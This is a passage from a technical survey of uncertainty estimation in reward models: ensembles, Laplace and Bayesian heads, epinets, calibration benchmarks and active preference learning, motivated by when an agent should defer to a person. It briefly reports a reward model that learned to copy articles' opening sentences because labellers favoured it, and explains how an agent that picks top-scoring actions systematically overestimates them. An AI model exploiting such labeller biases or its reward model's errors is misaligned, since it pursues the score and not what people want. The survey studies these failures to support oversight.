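Dropout takes little compute, but the spread in its scores need not match how much the data leave uncertain. In the two-feature example, suppose a linear head has a weight of 2 on space and its weight on permanence has shrunk to 0. If dropout is applied to the features at a rate of 0.1, and the surviving features are scaled up to keep the average the same, the score for (1, 0) has a standard deviation of 2 × √(0.1/0.9) = 0.67 and the score for (0, 1) has a standard deviation of zero. Dropout therefore produces uncertainty about the feature with 99 comparisons behind it and none about the feature with no evidence. If the weight stayed at 2, a million comparisons would leave the 0.67 unchanged. The effect is less stark in a deeper network,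 but the dropout rate, which the developer picks, still helps to set the size of u.

### A Bayesian output layer

With the features frozen, a linear head has few enough weights for a nearly exact Bayesian treatment. The reward is r = θᵀz, the sum of each feature in z times its weight in θ. Each weight has a normal prior with mean zero and variance 1/λ. Training finds the most probable weights given the comparisons. The Laplace approximation then replaces the posterior with a multivariate normal distribution centred on those weights, which is narrower in directions where the posterior curves more sharply at its peak. If a small change in a weight makes the comparisons much less probable, the curvature is high and little uncertainty remains.

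The matrix H records this curvature:

H = λI + Σ w · (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

The sum runs over the comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the chosen and rejected responses, and I is the identity matrix. The factor w equals p(1 − p), so a comparison that the model found hard to predict counts for more than one with an obvious answer. The uncertainty of a new response is

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

Like earlier work, *RewardUQ* leaves out w so that developers can update H one comparison at a time. Since w is never more than 0.25, leaving it out gives every comparison at least four times the weight it should have. When the data outweigh the prior, this makes u at most half of what the full formula would give.

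In the two-feature example, the chosen and rejected responses always differ by 1 in space and never differ in permanence. Without w, and with λ = 1, the 99 comparisons give H = diag(100, 1), a matrix with 100 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then u = √(1/100) = 0.1 for the input (1, 0) and u = √(1/1) = 1 for the input (0, 1), so the head's uncertainty is ten times larger for permanence than for space.

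H also shows which new data would help. Halving the uncertainty about space would take 300 more comparisons like the first 99, while halving the uncertainty about permanence would take three comparisons between a permanent deletion and a recoverable one that frees the same space.

To compare two responses, the formula should be applied to the difference between their features. A permanent deletion of 2 gigabytes has u = 1.02 and one of 1 gigabyte has u = 1.00, almost all of it from permanence. The difference between their features is (1, 0), which has u = 0.1. The agent can therefore be fairly sure which deletion people would choose and still have no idea whether either is better than doing nothing. Separate ranges around the two scores hide this, because they allow permanence to matter a lot for one deletion and little for the other.

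Zhang and colleagues use a similar formula, but their matrix M adds up the features of each response separately instead of the differences between responses. M therefore measures how familiar a response is, whereas H measures what the comparisons have determined about it. The two can give very different results. In the example, a permanent deletion of 1 gigabyte is one of the training responses, so M gives it an uncertainty of about 0.1 before scaling. H gives it 1.0, because no comparison shows how the deletion ranks against leaving the folder alone, which an agent needs to know before deciding whether to ask.

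Zhang and colleagues also prove that, for an infinitely wide network, the error of the predicted reward is with high probability at most a multiple of their uncertainty estimate plus a constant. They leave out the constant because it is the same for every response and so doesn't affect how responses rank by uncertainty. But the constant matters for an agent deciding whether to interrupt someone, because that agent needs the absolute size of the error.

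A method that works on frozen features z cannot recover a distinction that z does not contain. Suppose the language model never learned to distinguish permanent deletion from the recycle bin, so it gives both the features (1, 0). Then u is 0.1 in both cases, however new permanent deletion is to the system. Zhang and colleagues argue that pretraining on huge amounts of text makes a language model's features general enough, but *RewardUQ* found that the methods with frozen features depended heavily on which language model supplied the features.

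Laplace-LoRA partly addresses this by applying the same idea to the adapter weights inside the network. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applies it to a reward model after ordinary training, which leaves the predicted reward unchanged and puts a normal distribution around it. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), the method estimates the curvature for the adapter weights, then calculates J, which measures how much the output would change if each adapter weight changed slightly. The variance of the output is JΣJᵀ, where Σ is the inverse of the curvature matrix. This is the linear layer's formula with J in place of the features. Two responses with identical last-layer features can therefore have different uncertainties if their predicted rewards depend on the adapter weights in different ways.

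The full curvature matrix would be too large to store. An adapter matrix of 16 by 4,096 has 65,536 weights, so its full curvature matrix would have 4.3 billion entries. The method approximates it with a product of a 16 by 16 matrix and a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which together have fewer than 17 million entries. The bell curve around the trained weights also has only one peak, so it misses any very different reward function that explains the comparisons equally well. An ensemble might include both functions by luck.

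The methods differ by orders of magnitude in the computing resources they need. The figures below are rough calculations for a reward model with 7 billion parameters and 4,096 features. They use the head sizes from *RewardUQ* and the share of weights that Zhai and colleagues trained for an ensemble of five adapters on a model of that size.

| Method | Extra numbers to store | Language-model runs per response |
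|---|---|---|
| Five full reward models | 28 billion | 5 |
| Five low-rank adapters | About 90 million | 5 |
| Twenty small heads | About 11 million | 1 |
| Bayesian linear layer | About 17 million | 1 |
| Dropout before a reward head | None | 1 |

### Epistemic neural networks

An epistemic neural network takes a second input, called an index, besides the prompt and response. Each value of the index selects a different plausible reward function, and the developer samples many values to see how much the reward varies. An ordinary ensemble fits this description, with the member's number as the index. The epinet is a cheaper design that adds a small network to a conventional one. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) gives the formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

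f(x, i) = μ(x) + σ(φ(x), i)

Here μ is the conventional network, φ(x) its features, i a list of random numbers and σ the epinet. Training the epinet does not change the features it receives.

The epinet combines a fixed random network with a trainable network that learns to correct it. For example, the fixed network might add 0.8 to the score under one index and subtract 0.8 under another. On responses like those in the data, the trainable network learns to cancel both, so the index makes no difference. On other responses the cancellation may fail, and the scores vary with the index. The method therefore relies on the trainable network not generalising too well. If its correction carries over to a response whose score the data don't determine, the uncertainty about that response disappears.

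*Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) evaluates such networks by their joint predictions, which cover several outcomes at once. Suppose two people with the same tastes judge the same pair of responses. A model that treats each person's choice as a coin toss predicts that they will agree half the time. A model that assumes both people firmly prefer the same response, but gives each response a 50% chance of being the preferred one, predicts that they will always agree. Both models give 50% for either person alone, so only a joint prediction shows whether the choice is random or the preference is unknown. The paper also proves, as a sanity check, that an epinet can match exact Bayesian linear regression in a simple linear setting.

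*Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) reports that, in image recognition, an epinet makes much better joint predictions than an ensemble, with little more computation than the underlying network needs. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) applies an epistemic neural network to reward modeling and uses it to choose which responses to show people. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) choose responses using an ensemble of small heads on a language model of 9 billion parameters. They update both the language model and the heads after each batch of comparisons, so the features the heads take as input are not frozen.

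### Networks that output their own uncertainty

Some reward models output a mean and a variance. In these models, the reward a person perceives is the mean plus random noise with that variance, and her choice then follows the Bradley-Terry formula. As *RewardUQ* explains, noise in the reward moves the predicted probability towards 50%. If the noise in the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 2, an option that leads by 2 points has about a 77% chance of being chosen, compared with 88% without noise.

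Training therefore raises the variance where people's choices are less consistent than the scores imply, so the variance captures aleatoric uncertainty. For a response unlike anything in the data, the variance is an extrapolation, just like the score. The network may output a low variance for a command that deletes files because annotators always agreed about polite conversation. To estimate epistemic uncertainty as well, developers can train an ensemble of such networks. The average of their variances then estimates the randomness in people's choices, and the spread of their means estimates the epistemic uncertainty.

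In variational methods, the developer picks a simple family of distributions and trains the network to output the member that best approximates the posterior. The training loss has two parts. The first is lower when the distribution explains the recorded choices better. The second is a KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution is from the prior.

Duan and colleagues give each response a random list of non-negative factors and multiply them by a random list of weights that all responses share. The factors represent ambiguity in the response and account for aleatoric uncertainty, while the shared weights account for epistemic uncertainty. If the factors are fixed and the weights are independent, the epistemic variance is the sum of each squared factor times the variance of its weight. A response is therefore uncertain if it activates a factor whose weight is still uncertain given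 the data. The method needs only one network, and sampling from it takes little compute. But as with frozen features, the method cannot detect an unfamiliar feature of a response unless some factor represents it.

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) describes a reward model that can revise its distribution without retraining. Its prompt includes 1 to 16 examples of a person's past choices. The model outputs a utility score and a confidence score for each response. From the scores for two responses, it builds a beta distribution over the probability that the person prefers one to the other. The distribution's mean μ is the usual Bradley-Terry probability, and its concentration τ comes from the two confidence scores. The standard deviation is √(μ(1 − μ)/(τ + 1)), so with μ = 0.8 it is 0.18 if τ is 4 and 0.04 if τ is 99.

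This design suits deference in one respect, because an owner's answer to a question could go straight into the prompt as new evidence. But the confidence output is less informative than it looks. Training penalizes the beta distribution for departing from a uniform one, and weights the penalty by λ/N, where N is the number of examples and λ is a setting. Hong and colleagues prove that, for a single recorded choice, the loss is lowest when τ = 2 + N/λ. They do this to show that the optimum is finite, which discourages extreme scores. However, the formula depends only on N and λ, not on the content of the examples or their relevance to the question.

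With 16 examples, the best τ is 18 if λ is 1 and 162 if λ is 0.1. Hong and colleagues tried both values of λ. The same algebra shows that when people's choices on a pair conflict, the best μ moves towards 50% but the best τ does not change. A trained network will not reach this optimum exactly, so its confidence may still vary with the input in informative ways, although the training loss does not favour such variation.

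### Bayesian inference from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from what a person does instead of from her comparisons. It looks for the reward function that would explain her behaviour, and the Bayesian version looks for a distribution over such functions. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, describe the usual assumption that a demonstrator chooses better actions more often but not always:

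P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b))

Q(s, a) is the total reward she can expect if she takes action a in situation s and acts optimally afterwards. The parameter β measures how reliably she picks the best action.

The standard method for sampling from the posterior is Markov chain Monte Carlo. It proposes a small change to the current reward function, checks how well the changed function explains the demonstrations, and keeps or rejects it by a rule that makes the kept functions a sample from the posterior. Every check requires the optimal Q for the proposed function, which means solving the whole task again. In a video game that can take hours or days, and even at one hour each, 100,000 proposals would take more than 11 years.

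Brown and colleagues avoid this with a method called Bayesian REX, which requires a ranking of the demonstrations or at least some comparisons between them. The method scores each proposed reward function with the Bradley-Terry formula, using the total reward it gives each demonstration, without solving the task. They also train a network to produce features, freeze it, and make the reward a weighted sum of the features. They add up each demonstration's features once in advance, so checking a proposal takes only a few multiplications. On a personal laptop, the method produced 100,000 samples for Atari games in five minutes.

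Samples have an advantage over a single u because they can represent a posterior that isn't a bell curve, and an agent can use them to calculate the value of deferring directly. Suppose an action's value, compared with doing nothing, is 6, 4, 2 or −8 under four equally probable reward functions. The average is 1. A reliable human would block the action in the last case, which replaces the −8 with zero and raises the average to 3, so deferring is worth 2.

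Bayesian REX samples only the weights of the last layer, so it has the same limitation as the Bayesian linear head. Even if the samples vary widely in how much weight they give each feature, they can all omit a danger that none of the features represents.

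## Measurements of calibration on human preference data

Nobody can observe the true reward of a response, so researchers can't check a reward model's uncertainty directly. They can only compare its predicted probability that a person prefers one response to another with the choices people made. A model can pass this test even if it can't distinguish disagreement between people from its own lack of data, and the off-switch argument depends on that distinction.

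### An ensemble tested on summaries

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested both the total probabilities and the epistemic part. They used people's comparisons of automatically written summaries of Reddit posts, with 92,858 for training and 50,719 for testing. They also used 2,284 comparisons of news article summaries as an out-of-distribution test.

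Their main reward models had 417 million parameters. Each ensemble member started as a copy of the same pretrained language model, a small version of DeepMind's Gopher, with a new random output layer. They fine-tuned the whole network. For each member, they randomly gave every comparison a weight of 2 or 0, so each member learned from a different half of the data.

The total probabilities were well calibrated on both the Reddit posts and the news articles, and calibration improved with larger models and more data. The 417-million-parameter model's confidence roughly matched its accuracy, even though it agreed with the human labellers on only about 62% of the test comparisons.

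To isolate the epistemic part, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labellers with an "oracle", a reward model trained on all the human comparisons. If the oracle predicted a 70% chance that the first summary would be preferred, they drew an artificial label that favored it with probability 0.7. They then trained an ensemble on a subset of these labels. Because they knew the oracle's exact probabilities, they could calculate the ensemble's error on each pair separately from the randomness in the labels. An ensemble that also predicted 70% had no error on that pair, even if the label happened to favor the second summary.

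If the ensemble estimates its uncertainty well, its members should disagree most on the pairs where its error is largest. Gleave and Irving measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, the highest in any of their experiments. Squaring 0.36 gives 0.13, so disagreement accounted for about 13% of the variation in error.

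To see what this would mean for an agent that asks for help, suppose that disagreement and error are related like two correlated normal variables. If the agent asked a person about the 10% of its decisions on which the members disagree most, it would catch about a quarter of its worst errors (the largest 10%). Asking about the same number of decisions at random would catch a tenth of them. Even if the agent asked about the half of its decisions with the most disagreement, it would still miss about a quarter of its worst errors.

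The oracle design also leaves out some errors. If the labellers liked long summaries and the oracle learned to reward length, an ensemble that learned the same bias would count as accurate. Disagreement is least able to reveal these shared errors, so 0.36 may overstate how well it tracks departures from what people want.

### Choosing labels by uncertainty

Gleave and Irving also tried to put the uncertainty to use. They let a reward model choose 4,096 training comparisons and revealed the human labels only for those. At each step they drew 16 comparisons at random and kept the one that looked most informative. They tried three ways of choosing it:

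- the comparison with p closest to 50%
- the comparison on which the members' values of p varied most
- the comparison to which a randomly picked member gave the highest reward

None of these did significantly better than choosing at random.

The first rule failed because people disagree on many of the pairs with p near 50%, so the labels were mostly noise. The second rule was supposed to avoid this by using only epistemic uncertainty. The low correlation in the oracle experiment suggests that it failed largely because the uncertainty estimates were poor. Another possible reason is that the pairs were all about equally informative, in which case no rule would have helped much. Gleave and Irving also note that they could choose only from existing pairs, and that newly written pairs might have been more informative.

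Christiano and colleagues had used a similar variance rule for Atari games and simulated robots, and it helped in around three quarters of their tasks. Gleave and Irving suspect that the difference comes from pretraining. Fine-tuning needs few labels because the network stays close to the pretrained model, but this also keeps members fine-tuned from the same model close to each other. They suggest pretraining several smaller language models separately instead of one large one. They didn't run that experiment, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

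They also suggest that thousands of members might be enough, extrapolating from the improvement between three members and 42. That extrapolation may not hold, because part of the improvement probably came from measuring the disagreement more precisely. For normally distributed scores, a variance estimated from three members has a sampling error as large as the variance itself. With 42 members the sampling error is only about a fifth of the variance, so adding more members would improve precision little.

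### Four methods on newer models

*RewardUQ* compares an ensemble of small heads, an ensemble of low-rank adapters, dropout and a Bayesian linear layer. The researchers trained each method on UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), a Skywork dataset (77,000) and the Tulu 3 mixture (273,000). An AI judge produced the UltraFeedback labels, so agreement with them is only indirect evidence about people. The researchers tested the methods on RewardBench, a public benchmark of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

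The language models came from the Qwen 3 family and had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers also used versions of Qwen 3 that Skywork had tuned to predict rewards, using about 26 million preference pairs. They ran the adapters and dropout only on models with up to 4 billion parameters because these methods need more computation.

The paper presents detailed calibration results for two of the general Qwen 3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, both trained on UltraFeedback. All the methods had an expected calibration error below 0.1 for p and below 0.01 for the bounds on p. Across all runs, these errors were typically below 0.10 and 0.04. The paper singles out the ensemble of small heads on general Qwen 3 as the exception, because its bound error rose sharply at 32 billion parameters, possibly due to overfitting.

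An expected calibration error just under 0.1 is not especially reassuring, because the invented model in the first section had an error of 0.065 and was still wrong five times as often as it should have been in its most confident bin. The researchers also tuned for calibration when choosing settings such as the learning rate, first discarding any whose calibration error on held-out UltraFeedback data exceeded 0.05 for p or 0.01 for the bounds.

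*RewardUQ* also counts how often each method is confidently wrong, which for an agent means acting without asking when it should have asked. A prediction is confident if the reward ranges of the two responses don't overlap. Let W be the share of predictions that are correct, CT the share that are confident and correct, and CF the share that are confident and wrong. The ranking score is

RS = CT / (W + 0.2(1 − W)) − CF / ((1 − W) + 0.2W)

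Suppose a method gets 80 of 100 comparisons right, 40 of them confidently, and is confidently wrong on 5. Its score is 0.40/0.84 − 0.05/0.36 = 0.34. If it is confidently wrong on 10 instead, the score falls to 0.20, although its accuracy is still 80%.

The Bayesian linear layer had the best score in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of small heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the choice between these two methods. Both use frozen features and improved substantially when they started from a Skywork reward model. When they started from a general Qwen 3 model, they did worse than the adapters and dropout, which adjust the language model itself.

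Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. As models grew, their confident correct predictions increased faster than their confident errors decreased. The smallest models instead mostly kept p near 50%, although they were slightly overconfident when they moved away from it. Gleave and Irving found better calibration in larger models, but their largest had only 1.3 billion parameters, and they measured the total probabilities rather than confident errors.

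### Why the bound error can be low

The low bound errors are less informative than they seem. *RewardUQ* computes the lower bound on p from the bottom of the first response's reward range and the top of the second's, and the upper bound from the top of the first and the bottom of the second. If the two rewards are 1 and 0 and both ranges extend 1 point either side, the margin between the rewards lies between −1 and 3, and p between 27% and 95%.

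The researchers then sort the lower bounds into bins and compare the average bound in each bin with how often people preferred the first response:

bound error = average over bins of max(lower bound − observed frequency, 0)

Each bin counts in proportion to its share of the comparisons. The researchers include every pair in both orders, so the error for upper bounds is identical.

The formula penalises a lower bound only for being too high. Suppose people prefer the first response 70% of the time. A range of 80% to 90% counts as an error because its lower bound is 10 points too high, but ranges of 65% to 75%, 27% to 95% and 0% to 100% all have no error. A model that returned 0% to 100% for every comparison would therefore have a bound error of zero, even though it would be useless for deciding when to ask.

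Combining separate ranges also tends to make the result wide, because it ignores any uncertainty the two responses share. The ranking score partly corrects for this, because wide ranges overlap and a prediction with overlapping ranges gets no credit for confidence. Bound error is therefore informative only alongside the share of confident predictions.

Averaging can hide errors too. If half the lower bounds in a bin are 20 points too high and half are 20 points too low, the bin's bound error is zero. Studies that pool different tasks have the same problem. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares five methods on non-language tasks and finds that PreferenceEKF and LLMCMC have the lowest calibration error. But its calibration diagrams combine all tasks and random seeds, so overconfidence on one task could cancel underconfidence on another.

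### Data unlike the training set

Deference matters most where the training data give little guidance, so a good test should include unfamiliar data. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the preference dataset HelpSteer2-Preference and tested it on RewardBench and RM-Bench. In the hard part of RM-Bench, the paired responses differ subtly in content and their style can be misleading. Xu and colleagues report that even a strong existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, picked the better response in only 46.6% of these pairs, below the 50% expected by chance.

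Their own model takes both responses together and predicts the difference in reward, which avoids the arbitrary constants in separate scores. Its uncertainty comes from a method called SNGP (spectral-normalized Gaussian process), which resembles the Bayesian linear layer but aims to make uncertainty grow with distance from the training data. The model divides its predicted difference g by an uncertainty factor u, which is at least 1:

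p = sigmoid(g / u)

If g is 2, p is 88% for a familiar pair with u = 1 and 73% for an unfamiliar pair with u = 2. This method doesn't need several models to disagree, so it could flag an unfamiliar pair even when every member of an ensemble would make the same mistake.

Average uncertainty was higher on both benchmarks than on HelpSteer2-Preference. It was still higher when Xu and colleagues compared pairs with similar predicted differences in reward, so u contained information that the size of the difference didn't. When they divided each benchmark into tenths by uncertainty, accuracy tended to fall as uncertainty rose. They report p-values below 10⁻²⁹ for RewardBench and 10⁻¹³⁶ for RM-Bench. These leave little doubt that the relationship exists, but they don't mean it is strong, because in a sample of 3,000 pairs a correlation of about 0.2 would give a p-value of roughly 10⁻²⁹.

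Xu and colleagues then sent the most uncertain pairs to a stronger language model, which reasoned about them before giving a verdict. This improved accuracy more than sending the same number of random pairs. The finding is compatible with Gleave and Irving's result because the two experiments used uncertainty for different purposes. Gleave and Irving wanted labels that would improve the reward model's predictions on other pairs. Xu and colleagues replaced the reward model's answer on the uncertain pair itself, which helps whenever that answer would have been wrong, even if the reward model learns nothing.

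Handing over a single decision is closer to deference, so the result is encouraging. But the decision went to another model rather than a person, and the experiment could succeed as long as u ranked pairs in a useful order, even if its magnitude was wrong.

### Models that predict success

Researchers can test calibration more directly on process reward models. These models score the steps of a solution, usually to a maths problem, by predicting the probability that the solution will end in a correct answer. Researchers can estimate the true probability by having a language model complete the same partial solution many times. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed, the probability is about 75%. Human preference datasets allow a comparable estimate for a single pair of responses only if many people judge that pair.

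*Know What You Don't Know* finds that process reward models without further calibration consistently overestimate the chance of success, especially when a weaker language model has to finish the solution. Fine-tuning a process reward model on measured success rates removed most of this bias. Simpler corrections did badly on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, which were out of distribution.

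Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, divide a reward model's error into a part from imperfect learning and a part from a change of language model. Suppose the reward model predicts an 85% chance of success from some step, the language model that produced its training labels would succeed from there 80% of the time, and the language model now solving the problem would succeed 50% of the time. Of the 35-point error, 5 points come from imperfect learning and 30 from the change of language model. A similar error arises if a reward model is trained on one group of annotators and then used for somebody who wants different things.

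When Qiao and colleagues kept the language model the same, the prediction errors on familiar types of problem varied but centred on zero. The errors were much larger on a set of geometry problems left out of training. With a weaker language model, the predictions were too high on average, and the overestimate was larger on out-of-distribution problems.

Their remedy is a probability distribution over 20 reward heads. A small network takes each partial solution as input and gives more weight to the heads it predicts will be reliable there. It learns this from held-out data on how well each head predicted the number of successes in 16 attempts. A second step moves weight towards the heads with the lowest predictions. The table gives the expected calibration error on benchmarks that combine images and text.

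| Language model finishing the solution | Benchmark | Ordinary process reward model | Belief over 20 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | MathVision | 0.321 | 0.210 |
| InternVL3-8B | MathVista | 0.148 | 0.111 |
| InternVL3-8B | Average of four | 0.257 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Average of four | 0.226 | 0.158 |

The improvement is consistent, but an average error of 0.186 is still large. Predicting a distribution also wasn't enough to reduce the error. BetaPRM, another method in the comparison, predicts a beta distribution for each step, but its average error with InternVL3-8B was 0.286, worse than the ordinary model's.

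Data from the new setting helped more. The error of Qiao and colleagues' method fell to 0.126 when they took the held-out success rates from InternVL3-8B, the language model they used in the test. The fine-tuning method from *Know What You Don't Know* reached an error of 0.187 with the same held-out data, and three standard corrections that only rescale the finished predictions stayed at 0.28 or above.

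Part of the improvement comes from lowering every prediction in a setting where predictions are usually too high. If two heads predict 60% and 80% and start with equal weight, the second step gives the lower one about 98% of the weight, so the final prediction is 60.4% instead of 70%. Lowering predictions would make calibration worse if the reward model were underestimating the chance of success. The calibration figures also apply only to the final prediction, which combines the 20 heads into one number. They don't show whether the spread between the heads is the right size, and an agent would need an accurate spread to decide whether to ask.

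### Ready-made pairs and chosen actions

A reward model is calibrated on preference data when it predicts labellers' choices, including their mistakes. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and produced a model that just copied the opening sentences of each article. The researchers on that project thought that labellers under time pressure had preferred copied text because they could easily be sure it was accurate. A reward model could predict those labellers' choices perfectly, with no uncertainty, and still be wrong about what makes a good summary.

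The people in these datasets also chose only between two summaries, so calibration on their choices doesn't test the comparison between acting and doing nothing that the off-switch game requires.

Some methods offer a guarantee instead of a measured calibration error. *SCOPE* (2026) describes a language-model judge that declines to compare two responses when it is too uncertain. The method guarantees that the error rate among the judgements it does make will not exceed a chosen level, such as 10%. The guarantee requires exchangeability (roughly, that new pairs come from the same source as the labelled pairs used to calibrate the judge). An agent that searches for high-scoring actions breaks this condition, because its search determines which cases come up.

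Suppose an agent considers 100 actions that are all worth 0, and its reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest score will be about 1.25 on average. A randomly picked action would be overestimated by that much only about once in 160 cases, so the reported uncertainty of 0.5 could look accurate in a test on random actions. But the agent always picks the highest-scoring action, so it overestimates its chosen action by about 1.25 on average. Random pairs from a fixed dataset would rarely include an action overestimated by this much.

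## Experiments in which uncertainty selects the questions put to people

Researchers can also evaluate a reward model's uncertainty through active preference learning, in which the system uses that uncertainty to pick the comparisons that people judge, instead of drawing them at random. If the uncertainty is informative, the system should need fewer answers to learn the same amount. The system does query people, but during training, when the agent has no decision to hand over.

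### The loop and the selection rules

Each round of the loop has four steps:

1. The policy generates candidates, such as several responses to one prompt or many short clips of a robot moving.
2. A selection rule scores pairs of candidates by how much the reward model would learn from a person's choice between them.
3. A person, or a program standing in for one, judges the pairs with the highest scores.
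4. The developers retrain the reward model on the answers, which changes the reward distribution and therefore the next round of questions.

The rules define "informative" differently. Suppose an ensemble's four equally probable members score five things an agent could do with an old folder.

| Option | Members 1 and 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compress it | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Archive it | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
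| Delete it | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Email it to the whole office | −4 | −8 | −4 |
| Print every file | −8 | −4 | −8 |

Three of the possible pairs show how the rules come apart. Here p is the probability that a person prefers the option named first.

| Pair | p in members 1 to 4 | Average p | Standard deviation of p | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compress or archive | 52%, 52%, 52%, 52% | 52% | 0 | 0 bits |
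| Delete or compress | 88%, 88%, 88%, 12% | 69% | 0.33 | 0.37 bits |
| Email or print | 98%, 98%, 2%, 98% | 74% | 0.42 | 0.70 bits |

The lowest-confidence rule picks the pair whose average p is closest to 50%, so it selects the question of whether to compress or archive. But all four members already predict that people are split on this, so either answer leaves each member's probability at 25%.

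Information gain avoids this mistake. It is the entropy of the average p minus the average entropy of the members' values of p, where entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is, in bits. The subtraction removes the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew which member was right, so a pure matter of taste scores zero. Choosing the question with the highest information gain selects the email-or-print pair, and so does choosing the one with the largest disagreement in p. The answer would teach the agent a lot about which member is right, but it wouldn't help the agent choose what to do, because every member rates both options as terrible.

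Double Thompson sampling draws a member at random and picks the option to which it assigns the highest reward, then keeps drawing until it finds a member that ranks a different option highest. In this example, the agent always asks the person to choose between deleting and compressing the folder. If the person prefers deletion, the probability of member 4 falls from 25% to 4%. If she prefers compression, that probability rises to 71%, the expected reward of deletion falls from 3 to about 1.2, and the agent should compress the folder instead.

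Some systems measure disagreement by counting ensemble members' votes. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) defines it as q(1 − q), where q is the fraction of members that favour the first option. This ignores how strongly each member favours it. If three members give the first option a 51% chance of being preferred and a fourth gives it 49%, the score is 0.19, the same as if three gave it 98% and the fourth 2%. Questions that are matters of taste can therefore return to the top of the list of what to ask.

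### Robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues used three reward models. They generated ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and kept the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. To test this rule, they repeated the training with randomly selected pairs. In this test, a program chose the clip with the higher true reward from each pair, making 700 choices for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game.

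The paper shows the random baseline as a learning curve for each task. In some tasks, selecting questions by disagreement did worse than selecting them at random. Christiano and colleagues call their rule a crude approximation and say that questions would ideally be chosen by the expected value of the answer.

People answered the questions in other runs, but the paper doesn't compare selecting questions by disagreement with selecting them at random in those runs. On most of the robot tasks, a human answer was 50% to 100% as useful as a simulated one, so a saving measured with simulated answers may not carry over to human ones.

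### Language models with a simulated labeller

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* reports a large benefit from selecting questions by uncertainty. For each prompt, Google's small language model Gemini Nano generated 100 responses, and a selection rule picked two of them to compare. The reward model was an ensemble of ten small heads. The labeller was a separate reward model, built on the larger Gemini Pro and trained on human comparisons. It sampled its answers using probabilities from the Bradley-Terry formula, and it gave the same answer to a repeated question only 62% of the time on average. Two people drawn at random from a population that split 74 to 26 on every pair would agree about as often.

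To measure progress, the researchers had each reward model pick the best of 100 new responses to each of 2,048 test prompts. They then calculated how often the simulated labeller would prefer the chosen response to an ordinary one from Gemini Nano. The random baseline, which compared two responses taken straight from the language model, needed 30,000 questions to reach a rate that double Thompson sampling reached with about a tenth as many.

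Part of that advantage may come from comparing better responses rather than from using uncertainty, since Thompson sampling selects responses that might be the best, while random pairs mostly consist of two ordinary ones. The paper therefore includes Boltzmann exploration, which favours responses that a single reward model scores highly and uses no uncertainty. Double Thompson sampling beat it by a wide margin, which is good evidence that the uncertainty contributed.

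A rule that picked the pair with the largest variance in p did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. The researchers suggest that it kept selecting pairs for the information they would provide, whether or not that information helped identify good responses, which is the email-or-print problem.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) tested a Bayesian output layer on a much smaller language model, with 70 million parameters. The labeller was again a program, the existing reward model PairRM. The method picks the first response by Thompson sampling and the second by a weighted mix of how likely the response is to win and how uncertain the model is about the outcome. The table shows how accurately the finished reward models predicted preferences on unseen prompts.

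| How the method picked the second response | 1,400 answers, average of three runs | 3,500 answers, one run |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 56.1% | 54.9% |
| Uncertainty only | 59.6% | 58.7% |
| Equal mix | 59.7% | 61.6% |
| Predicted score only | 59.3% | 63.5% |

Every version beat random selection, but the evidence for using uncertainty is weak. With 3,500 answers, the best version was the one that ignored uncertainty when picking the second response. Cercola and colleagues say this is because exploration matters less once the reward model is accurate, though a model with 63.5% accuracy still has a lot of room to improve. The comparison also lacks a rule like Boltzmann exploration, which uses no uncertainty. The random baseline got slightly worse with two and a half times as many answers, which suggests that differences between single runs are noisy.

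### Answers from people

In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) used recorded human choices from the same summary datasets as Gleave and Irving, whose selection rules had done no better than random. They revealed each choice only when their method selected that comparison. Their ensemble consisted of small networks on top of a frozen 7-billion-parameter language model. It selected 320 comparisons at a time, up to about 24,000 in total.

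Choosing comparisons by plain information gain again did no better than choosing them at random on the Reddit posts. Melo and colleagues traced the failure to repeated prompts. Only about 70% of the prompts in a typical batch were distinct. The pool of more than 92,000 comparisons contained only about 14,000 distinct prompts, so many comparisons concerned the same post. If one comparison about a post had a high score, others about that post often did too. Asking about one of them would have made the rest less informative, but the scores stayed fixed until the batch was complete.

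To solve this, they added a bonus for prompts whose language-model features differed from those of prompts already selected. The bonus changes after every pick, even within a batch. With it, the method matched random selection using 33% fewer answers on Reddit posts and 68% fewer on news articles, which were out of distribution. The comparison used the average log probability that the model gave to the person's choice.

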